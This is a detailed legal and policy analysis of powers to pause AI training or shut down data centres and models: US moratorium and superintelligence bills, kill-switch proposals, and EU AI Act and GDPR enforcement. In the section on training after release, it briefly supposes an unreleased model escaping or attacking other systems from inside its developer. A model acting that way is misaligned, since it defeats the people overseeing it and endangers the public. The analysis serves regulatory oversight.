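Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214 on 25 March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". However, the bill would pause only "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". If it became law, a company could still start the largest training run its existing chips allowed.

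The bill defines an AI data centre by two alternative tests, and only one uses the 20-megawatt figure. Under the first, a site of any size qualifies if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. Under the second, a site qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that can each take at least 20 kilowatts, which are signs of densely packed AI hardware. A 5-megawatt site that runs models for millions of users could therefore fall under the freeze, while a 30-megawatt site of ordinary air-cooled web servers would not.

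Work on half-finished buildings would also have to stop, because construction may not "commence or proceed". The bill does not define "upgrading". Replacing old chips with faster ones probably counts, since that is the easiest way to add computing power to an existing building, but replacing a broken chip with an identical one probably does not.

The freeze would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills, harming the environment or taking subsidies, and allow local communities to reject them. A law that dealt only with dangerous models would not meet these conditions, but Congress could repeal the freeze outright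 at any time.

The conditions reflect the sponsors' aims, which go well beyond AI safety. The Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) describes a pause to protect workers, consumers and the environment. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's water use, noise, emissions and wages, but the bill does not require it to report how many chips a site has or how much training happens there. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine.

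The freeze would do little at first to halt a dangerous model. It would limit developers' computing power a year or two later, which might delay a generation of models, but it would give officials nothing to use in an emergency.

### A pause on training above a threshold

Sanders and Casar's later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would affect sites that are already running. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

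The bill would also pause large training runs until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. The Standard reported the threshold as 10^25 operations, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives no figure and refers only to "advanced AI development". If 10^25 is right, the pause would extend well beyond the largest companies, since on the estimate above a 20-megawatt site could reach that threshold in less than a month. Sanders calls the pause immediate, which suggests that a developer would have to stop a run already in progress.

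The ban itself might also apply to existing models, depending on how Congress defined superintelligence. The definition in the one-page summary covers a system that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet it. The press release of 23 September describes a system that exceeds people across most domains, which is a stricter standard.

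Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that, after the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and approval before deploying them. The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could seize assets connected with a violation. Those assets might include the chips, but the government could seize them only after someone had broken the law.

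The bill has supporters inside the companies it would pause. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that a ban on developing superintelligence "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future". In the Los Angeles Times article, the Associated Press gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances may improve when Democrats take control in January.

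The threshold is based on the computation a training run uses, but the pause still depends mainly on the developer. The sponsors' summaries describe duties and penalties for people and companies that develop AI, but none specifically for the owner of the computing facility. If a developer kept training in secret, the department would need access to the facility operator's records to find out, and the authority to give the operator orders if the developer ignored the department.

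### A duty to be able to cut off a customer

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a rule for operators of computing clusters as part of SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill. The rule covered clusters of connected machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. By the same estimate, such a cluster needs about 140 megawatts, seven times the figure in S. 4214. A 2024 US Senate bill also used 10^20 operations a second in its definition of a "covered data center".

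An operator of such a cluster would have needed written procedures for any customer that used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Under these procedures, the operator would have recorded who the customer was, how it paid and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

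SB 1047 did not tell operators when to use this ability, and it gave no official direct power to order a shutdown. The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke the bill's rules, so a shutdown order would have had to come from a court. The duty would still have been useful in an emergency, because an operator that already knew which machines a customer was using could have cut off that customer in minutes and left the other machines running.

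Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His veto message did not discuss the duty on operators, but SB 53, the frontier AI law California enacted in 2025, has no equivalent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes US state laws and bills as converging on a different requirement, that developers write and publish safety frameworks.

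### An official's power to stop a running site

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft came closest to a full power to halt facilities. It would have required permits for advanced AI, set up a dedicated government office and given officials emergency powers to stop work at a site. The office would have learned from the permits and hardware monitoring where the large clusters were and who was using them. The draft remained a model bill for Congress to copy, and the group's 2025 successor, the Responsible AI Act, concentrated on testing.

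As far as the published texts and summaries show, no bill pending in Congress in early December 2026 clearly lets an official shut down an operating data centre because of the AI work inside it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest, but its orders apply to AI systems, not to the sites that run them. The Kill Switch bill binds companies that operate AI products, and the FRONTIER Act covers a cloud company only if it knowingly helps a developer defy an order.

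Two other proposals concern data centres but would not create a power to stop them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. The Senate text sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill covers developers that start a training run above 10^26 operations. The department would also have to draft a plan for permanent oversight, with proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. That plan could lead to a power over sites, but only if Congress passed another law.

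The other is a package from Senator Mark Warner. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a client note from the law firm King & Spalding, it would give the government access to frontier models before release and create a tax, disclosure and enforcement regime for the data centres behind them.

Texas already has a law for cutting power to large data centres, though for a reason unrelated to AI safety. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 after a surge in requests to connect very large electricity users to the state grid. A customer that needs at least 75 megawatts and connects after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut its supply when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. The utility does not need a court order or any finding that the customer did something wrong. The law exempts some industrial sites and gas facilities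 that the state treats as critical.

A federal AI law could copy Texas's rule making cut-off equipment a condition of connecting to the grid, since installing it then is cheaper than adding it later. The rest of the Texas law would be less useful, because it gives no authority to keep a site's power off because of the model it is running, and grid emergencies usually last hours or days. In some emergencies, the grid operator can also ask large users to switch to their own backup generators. That relieves the grid but leaves the chips running, so an order to stop the computing would have to cover generators as well.

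British legislators have come closer than Congress to creating a power over operating data centres. In 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* reproduces the text, which would allow regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. Ministers would still have to make those regulations before the power existed. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that the amendment has more than ten supporters from several parties. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Lords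 committee was still collecting amendments to the bill in late August.

### Harm to other customers

A data centre may house work for hundreds of companies. S. 4214 expressly covers sites with several occupants, which causes few problems in a law about construction. If an official could shut down such a site, an order aimed at a dangerous model might also make a hospital's patient records unavailable. The June order against Anthropic cut off customers around the world, and closing a data centre in Virginia could likewise disrupt services in Europe.

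The damage depends on how narrowly a shutdown can be targeted. Under SB 1047, an operator would have been able to cut off only one customer. Sobel's amendment would let a minister choose between closing the whole data centre and shutting down one AI system inside it. Cutting the electricity is the least precise method, but it might be the only one left if the operator refused to help or no longer controlled its own network.

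An operator would also need legal protection. A cloud company that cuts off a customer without good reason breaks its contract, so it might delay obeying an order while its lawyers checked it. A law that relied on operators to act quickly would have to excuse them from damages when they obeyed in good faith.

The objection is much weaker for training than for inference. The largest training runs often fill a whole cluster with one developer's work, so shutting the cluster down affects few others. A released model such as GPT-5 runs in many data centres at once. Closing one would send its traffic to the rest, and closing all of them would stop everything else they host. OpenAI could switch off GPT-5 everywhere without closing any data centres. For a model customers already use, an order to the developer is the better tool as long as the developer obeys.

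### Work moved abroad

A developer that could not build or train in the United States might do so elsewhere. To prevent this, S. 4214 would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training or deployment, in any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American freeze. Those laws include federal approval of AI products, so other countries would need approval rules of their own. Few if any would qualify. The EU probably would not, because the AI Act lets providers release a model without the Commission's permission.

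The export ban would slow the construction of new sites abroad, at a high cost to American chipmakers and allied governments. It would not affect chips already in other countries, and the bill does not stop American companies from renting them. A developer could also copy a finished model to a foreign data centre in hours or days, so the ban would limit training more than the use of existing models.

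Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. According to the findings in S. 4214, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

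*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that shows how far such a system might have to go. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of training and tracked AI chips to check compliance, potentially for decades. A single country can still use a facility power against a model that is already causing harm, but it cannot rely on that power to keep the rest of the world from building a more capable one.

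### Training spread over many sites

Rules for large sites are easier to avoid if a developer can split a training run. If it rented 40,000 H100 chips from each of three cloud companies with no other large clusters, each cluster would have a capacity of 4 × 10^19 operations a second. That is below SB 1047's threshold, so none of the three companies would have had to check the customer or prepare to cut it off. Together, at a third of their theoretical speed, the clusters could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

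Splitting a training run across data centres is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging results, and connections between cities are slower than those inside one building. But Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, and researchers have since trained smaller models on machines in different countries by having the machines exchange results less often. A company with fast private links between its own sites can split a run most easily, and is also least likely to depend on an outside operator.

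A compute threshold like the one reported for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids this problem because it counts the whole run wherever the work happens. Officials would still have to find every site and send orders to all of them at about the same time, or the developer could continue on the remaining machines. To do that, they would need an up-to-date record of where the chips are and who is renting them, which S. 4214's reports on water, noise and wages would not provide.

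## What national authorities in the EU may still order

EU law divides the power to intervene between the Commission and authorities in the 27 member states. National authorities cannot use the AI Act to make a company withdraw a general-purpose model, but they can take a product built on the model off their own markets. A data protection authority can also forbid a company to process personal data. Italy's data protection authority did this to OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

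### Models: a right to ask the Commission

The Commission has "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, according to the copy of Article 88 published by the law firm activeMind.legal. This makes the best use of expertise held centrally at EU level, according to Recital 162 on the European Commission's website.

Article 74, which applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation to AI, supports the same division because, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it treats AI systems as products and does not mention models. A national authority that tried to ban GPT-5 itself as an unsafe product would therefore struggle to find a legal basis in the Act.

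A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, including its power under Article 93 to request a withdrawal. Under Article 88, the authority's request must be necessary and proportionate to help it do its work. Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not require the Commission to explain a refusal.

If an authority needs information about a model to finish investigating a high-risk system built on it, and has failed to get that information despite every appropriate effort, it can also ask the AI Office. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

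### Systems that break the rules

Article 79 gives national authorities their main power over AI systems. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the responsible provider, importer, distributor or business user to correct, withdraw or recall it.

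The authority sets the time limit, which cannot exceed 15 working days and may be shorter under the law for that type of product. The company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the order, so the two periods together can last five weeks. If the company does not act in time, the authority must impose provisional measures, such as a ban on supply or a recall in its own country. It must also notify the Commission and the other member states, which can object:

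| Step | Most breaches | Banned AI practices |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | Up to 15 working days | Up to 15 working days |
| Other states or the Commission may object to a national ban | Three months after notification | 30 days after notification |
| Commission decides whether the ban is justified, if anyone objects | Six months after notification | 60 days after notification |

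If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system on their own markets without undue delay. If the Commission upholds a contested ban, every member state must restrict the system. If the Commission rejects the ban, the country that imposed it must lift it. The Act does not suspend a ban during the dispute, so a company could lose access to a national market for six months because of a ban that the Commission then rejects.

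Even if only one national authority has intervened, the company must take appropriate corrective action on every affected system it has supplied in the EU.

For now, national authorities can apply Article 79 to only part of the Act. The postponed requirements for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They will generally not apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from a Spanish law firm, explains that one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline can be enough to exempt later units of the same type and model.

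National authorities can already enforce the Act's bans and its transparency rules. A new ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. If a firm built a "nudification" app on another company's image model, a national authority could order the firm to withdraw the app. The image model would stay on the market unless the Commission acted against it.

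### Systems that comply but are still dangerous

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or another public interest. After an evaluation, the authority must require the company to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk by a deadline the authority sets.

The article does not mention withdrawal or recall and has no equivalent of the provisional ban in Article 79. However, an authority could argue that withdrawal is an appropriate measure when nothing else removes the risk. The Commission must then review the national measure, decide whether it is justified and, if necessary, propose others.

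Article 82 can have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. It does not cover chatbots outside the high-risk categories, however harmful a national authority thinks they are.

### Systems reserved for the AI Office

Before July 2026, Article 75 let the AI Office supervise AI systems built by the provider of their underlying model, but it did not expressly exclude national authorities. The Digital Omnibus made the Office "exclusively competent" for these systems and for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

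A national authority therefore cannot use Article 79 to order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request with the facts and the rules it thinks OpenAI has broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it declines, it must give reasons, and the Act does not return the case to the national authority. If the Office plans to ban or recall a system, it must first notify the authority in each country concerned.

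The legislators left some systems with national authorities even when one company makes both the model and the system:

- AI in products covered by listed EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys;
- safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems provided by police forces and border authorities, and financial institutions' systems for their regulated services;
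- systems for use in the administration of justice.

National authorities also keep their powers over most deployers. If a hospital used ChatGPT in a way the Act forbids, the national authority could act against the hospital while the AI Office dealt with OpenAI. According to the European Parliament and Council, the Office's exclusive role covers a deployer only when it belongs to the same group as the provider.

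### A hospital product recalled in one country

Suppose an Irish company sells a product to hospitals in several countries. The product reads patients' notes and suggests drug doses, using GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. Doctors in Denmark find that the product misreads a common Danish abbreviation and sometimes suggests twice the correct dose.

Software that recommends doses is normally a medical device, so the case would go to the Danish authority that supervises devices. The procedures in device law replace those in Article 74 if they offer equivalent protection, and they also allow recalls. The authority could order the company to disable the product in Danish hospitals. The company would also have to check whether customers elsewhere were affected, but if the error occurred only in Danish notes, warning them might be enough.

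GPT-5 would stay on sale in Denmark. OpenAI could keep serving other customers there, including the firm with the legal research tool, and the same doctors could still use ChatGPT. This result makes sense if the Irish company caused the error, for example by failing to test its product on Danish records.

The result is less satisfactory if the error comes from GPT-5. Other companies might have built similar hospital products on the model, and the Danish authority would have to investigate each one separately. The authority could not order OpenAI to correct the model or stop supplying it. It could ask the Commission to do so, but the Commission would have no deadline to answer.

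If OpenAI had made the dosing product itself, the Danish authority could still recall it, because the AI Office has no exclusive power over medical devices. If the doctors had instead asked ChatGPT for a dose, the Office would normally supervise OpenAI.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The AI Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. National data protection authorities can still stop a company from handling personal data unlawfully, including when it does so through an AI model.

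On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT suffered a data breach. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for users in Italy without processing their data, so it blocked access from the country, although the Garante had not ordered it to withdraw a model.

The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and set conditions for OpenAI. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, the company promised to make its privacy policy more visible and give EU users a form to opt out of having their data used for training. It also introduced age checks. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, about four weeks after OpenAI switched it off.

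The later fine was much less successful. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other violations, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data and had not reported the 2023 data breach to it.

OpenAI challenged both penalties. In March 2025, a court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's decision a year later because the regulator no longer had authority over the case.

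The dispute depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the authority where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. When the Garante issued its ban in 2023, OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU, so each national authority could act in its own country. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened the penalty case, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU base.

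The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and said it had sent Ireland the files on continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for the distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case must move to the new lead authority if there is no final decision yet.

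The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court did not address the company's other objections. The court also said that the Garante had lawfully opened the case in January 2024. The judgment therefore casts little doubt on the emergency ban of 2023, which was not under challenge.

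Italy could not easily repeat that ban against OpenAI today, because the Irish authority now leads GDPR supervision of the company. In exceptional cases, however, the GDPR's urgency procedure lets another authority impose measures on its own territory for up to three months.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Garante ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores at about the same time.

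DeepSeek did not negotiate a return as OpenAI had. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary on the Cross-Border Data Forum's data law website, described the ban as still in force in March 2026 and DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market". DeepSeek had no EU base when the Garante acted, so the jurisdictional problem that undid OpenAI's fine did not arise at that stage.

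Even so, the order binds DeepSeek, which runs the chatbot, but not everyone who uses its models. The company had published the weights of its main models, so an Italian business could run one on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data.

### What data protection authorities can reach now

The lead authority can go further than a temporary national ban. In August 2024, the Irish authority applied to the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Meta paused similar training for nearly a year after pressure from the same authority, then resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way for users to object.

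These cases support the Cross-Border Data Forum article's view that regulators have changed companies' conduct more through direct pressure than through final penalties. They also depended on the misuse of personal data. A data protection authority would have much weaker grounds to act if a model helped criminals write malware, because the danger would not necessarily come from how the company handled personal data.

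Where the harm involves personal data, the AI Act and the GDPR can overlap. The Garante (2026) reports that it formally warned users of Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff about fake images, video and audio of real people. Since 2 December, the AI Act's ban on generating intimate images without consent has covered some of the same conduct. The AI Office would enforce that ban against the makers of Grok and ChatGPT, while the Garante could still act on a GDPR breach within the limits of the one-stop shop.

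Member states also keep their powers over national security, which Article 2 places outside the AI Act. A government could rely on these powers to bar its ministries from using a particular model. A general ban on selling the model would be harder to defend, because the EU courts do not let a government avoid EU law merely by citing national security.

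## Whether the EU power reaches training, internal use and data centres

The European authorities mostly act on models and products that people in the EU can already use. By then, a developer may have spent months training a model, and its staff may have used it for months more. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

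California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The AI Act has no such provision, and Pistillo, in an unreviewed preprint from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats whether the Act applies to internal use as an open question. The Act also has no rule for stopping a data centre, unlike some American proposals. Any EU power over training, internal use or data centres therefore has to come from provisions written mainly for other purposes.

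### Training before release

The Act's text clearly protects training. Article 2(8), in the copy kept by ETO, a Georgetown University project that collects AI laws, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models still in development. Recital 25 extends the exclusion to "product-oriented" work, so training a model for sale does not by itself bring a company under the Act.

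Other provisions imply that providers already have duties during development. Article 55, in the copy published by activeMind.legal, covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission before training ends.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take the second group of provisions further. They treat a model's life as starting with its "large pre-training run", the main run that builds its general abilities, which may follow smaller experiments. The provider should assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from that point. It should also estimate the run's total computation to within 30% before starting it, so a company whose estimate is above 10^25 FLOP could have to notify the Commission before the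 run begins.

The guidelines do not explain how this fits with Article 2(8). On a literal reading, a model still in training is not yet a general-purpose model, so Article 52's early notification would have nothing to apply to. The EU courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, so they would probably treat notification as a specific exception.

The duties in Article 55 are easier to reconcile with the exclusion. A provider that releases a model may have to show that it assessed the risks during training, and the Commission could fine it if it did not. This gives the provider a reason to be careful from the start of training, but the Commission has no legal power over the training run until the model is on the market. Pistillo similarly distinguishes whether the Act covers a model from what the provider of a covered model must do before release.

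The Commission could make a weak argument that its power reaches commercial models still in training. Under recital 97, the definition of a general-purpose AI model should leave out models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and a company training a commercial product arguably has another purpose as well. But training a product is development, and recital 25 expressly protects product-oriented development.

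Even if the Commission won that argument, Article 93 would be poorly suited to stopping a training run. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern supply. A pause in training would have to be a mitigation measure, so the Commission would first need to evaluate the unfinished model, and it could order the pause only for a model with systemic risk.

In practice, the Commission relies on persuasion during training. Its guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" at this stage, partly so that the model reaches the market on time. A provider that expects to sell in the EU has reason to cooperate, because the Commission could request a restriction as soon as the model is released, or try to keep it off the market with an interim measure.

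### Training after release

Article 2(8) no longer exempts a model once its provider places it on the market. Developers often continue training a released model, for example by rewarding it for solving harder programming problems. The guidelines treat any such training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

If OpenAI went on training GPT-5 in this way and the model became much better at breaking into computer networks, the Commission could evaluate it and request a pause in that training as a mitigation measure. OpenAI would reply that a version nobody in the EU can use poses no risk to the EU, and that keeping it unreleased is mitigation enough. The Commission's answer would depend on whether the unreleased version could endanger people in the EU, for example by escaping or by attacking other systems from inside the company.

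The Commission would at least have a good chance of seeing the new version that only employees use. If it is legally the same model as the released version, an evaluation of the released version can also cover it, because the Commission's testers can receive the same access as employees.

### An unreleased successor

Under the guidelines, a successor counts as the same model as one already on the market if it comes from further work on the same large pre-training run, whatever its name or version number. The EU power can then reach the successor too. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) puts it more bluntly: later development by the original provider is "never a new model", whether before or after release.

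If the developer starts a new large pre-training run, a new model lifecycle begins, and the Act's exclusions apply to that model until it is released. The strongest successors often come from new runs, so the rule is least useful for the models that regulators would most want to see early.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", is harder to classify. Suppose a company trained a very large teacher, kept it in-house and sold only the student. The Commission could argue that the student comes from the teacher's pre-training run, so selling the student also puts the teacher on the market. The guidelines support a broad meaning of "model" and mention distillation as one reason a model's boundaries are hard to draw.

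But the guidelines also let a provider leave the computation used to train the teacher out of the student's total. That suggests the teacher and student are separate models, at least where the student had its own pre-training run. The provider must still count the computation the teacher used to write private training text for the student, including text later discarded. Even so, the student might stay below 10^25 FLOP while a far more capable teacher remained inside the company.

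Treating several versions as one model can also help a provider. The guidelines apply the August 2027 deadline for older models to such a model throughout its life. A provider could therefore claim the extra year for a powerful version released in 2026 if an older version from the same pre-training run was already on the market. The same provider might argue that the versions were separate models if the Commission tried to restrict the newer one.

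A court might not accept the Commission's approach. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission adopted the broad meaning mainly to settle what providers must document and assess. The Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, treats each product, not each type, as placed on the market separately. Under the Blue Guide's approach, the sale of one version would do little to establish the legal status of another.

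### A company's use of its own model

The Act covers an AI system when someone places it on the market or puts it into service, and Article 3 defines putting into service to include supply "for own use in the Union". That definition covers a company that runs its own AI system in its EU offices. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market.

Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". If a company's engineers use a coding assistant built on its own unreleased model, that model could meet this description. But the recital exempts models that a company uses for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

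The Commission's best argument for reaching the most capable models is the recital's next sentence, which states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In answers published in December 2024, the Commission took this to mean that the internal-use exemption does not cover these models.

The 2025 guidelines are less explicit. Their list of ways to place a model on the market includes internal use that is essential for a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU, but it has no separate entry for internal use of a model with systemic risk. The list gives only examples, so the Commission has not clearly abandoned its earlier position, but a provider could point to the omission.

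Suppose a provider uses an unreleased model with systemic risk only to write code for its next model. The provider could argue that this work is not essential to any product, because no customer depends on a model that does not exist yet. Under the 2024 answers, the Commission would not need to address that argument, since the systemic risk alone would rule out the exemption. Under the 2025 list, the Commission would have to show that the provider's current service depends on the work.

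A more basic problem is the recital's limited legal weight. Pistillo cites Court of Justice case law that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot override it. Placing a model on the market requires supplying it, and a company that lets its own engineers use a model has arguably not supplied it to anyone.

The EU deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and Pistillo considers whether the AI Act might do the same. He admits that this reading strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that term and "putting into service". He finds the argument based on recital 97 more persuasive, because in-house models normally run inside a system that gives them tools, data and permissions.

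He also argues that excluding in-house models would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of a narrow, fairly weak AI system but not its use of its most capable models. That is a good policy argument, though legislators sometimes leave such gaps. Pistillo himself cites a view that the duties on models are a lighter version of those on systems, which would make lighter coverage less surprising.

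Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for "scientific research and development". Pistillo reads it narrowly, by comparison with the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates small, controlled laboratory work from work that serves a product. On his reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to study deception in a laboratory, but not one that improves the company's training methods or makes its chips work more efficiently.

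The comparison with the chemicals regulation is more useful on the purpose of research than on its scale. That regulation limits scientific research to less than one tonne of a substance a year, and AI research has no obvious equivalent limit. Pistillo points out that some pure science, such as the particle accelerator at CERN, is enormous. A company would also cite the GDPR, whose recitals give scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work.

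### Where the staff work

Even if the Commission won on all these points, the effect on an American developer would be limited, because the own-use rule covers use "in the Union". A model used only by engineers in California is not in service in the Union. If the company's Dublin office also used the model, the Commission could claim jurisdiction, but the company could respond by blocking that office's access.

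Article 2 also applies the Act to providers outside the EU when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company whose EU staff use research results produced by its in-house system. This basis is wider, but it covers systems and their output, and the Act has few rules for an ordinary research assistant or coding tool. The Commission would still need to rely on recital 97 to reach the model behind such a tool.

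The measures are also poorly suited to internal use. Withdrawal and recall are designed for products that have left the company. A restriction could require the provider to keep a model away from its EU staff, but that would not stop the internal use that matters most. A mitigation measure could go further, such as by requiring human approval before the model changed the company's own code. The Commission would need to carry out an evaluation first, and the provider could dispute its authority at every stage.

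### What signatories of the Code have promised

The Code of Practice covers more of these areas than the Act does. Under Measure 4.2 of its safety and security chapter, which Pistillo quotes, signatories may continue a model's "development", its supply on the market or its "use" only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks before continuing. The steps the Code lists include holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

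"Development" covers training and "use" covers the company's own work with the model, so a signatory to the Code has in effect promised to stop either if the risk is unacceptable. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, in a framework it shares with the AI Office, so a company could follow the Code in good faith and keep training a model that the Commission would have stopped.

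The Code's rule on stopping is voluntary. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Under the guidelines, a provider that does not sign may face more requests for information and access.

The Commission cannot fine a signatory just for breaking the Code, because Article 101 fines are for breaches of the Act. But failing to keep a commitment in the Code would be useful evidence that the provider had neglected its Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risk. If the model had never been released outside the company, the Commission would again have to show that the Act applied.

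A binding commitment under Article 93(3) would avoid most of that argument if the provider of a model with systemic risk offered to pause a training run. Without a new law, this is the most realistic way for the Commission to obtain an enforceable pause. However, the provider would have to volunteer it, and the Commission could not dictate its terms.

### Provisions that touch the computers

Several EU rules mention or affect the machines that train and run models. They differ in whom they bind and in what an authority can use them for:

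| Provision | What it covers | Who must comply | Could it stop the machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure | Model provider | Not directly |
| Implementing regulation, Article 2(2) | Access to hosting infrastructure for testing | Model provider | No |
| Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14 | Entry to premises and blocking of online products | Suppliers of AI systems, and online services as a last resort | It could block a website or app |
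| NIS2 directive | Cybersecurity of important services | Cloud and data centre companies, among others | Possibly, over a security problem |
| GDPR | Handling of personal data | Companies that decide how to use the data, and their hosts | Yes, for work on personal data |

The security duty in Article 55(1)(d) is meant to prevent theft or sabotage of the model. It falls on the model's provider even when the provider rents the machines, so the provider has to get the necessary protection through its contract with the cloud company.

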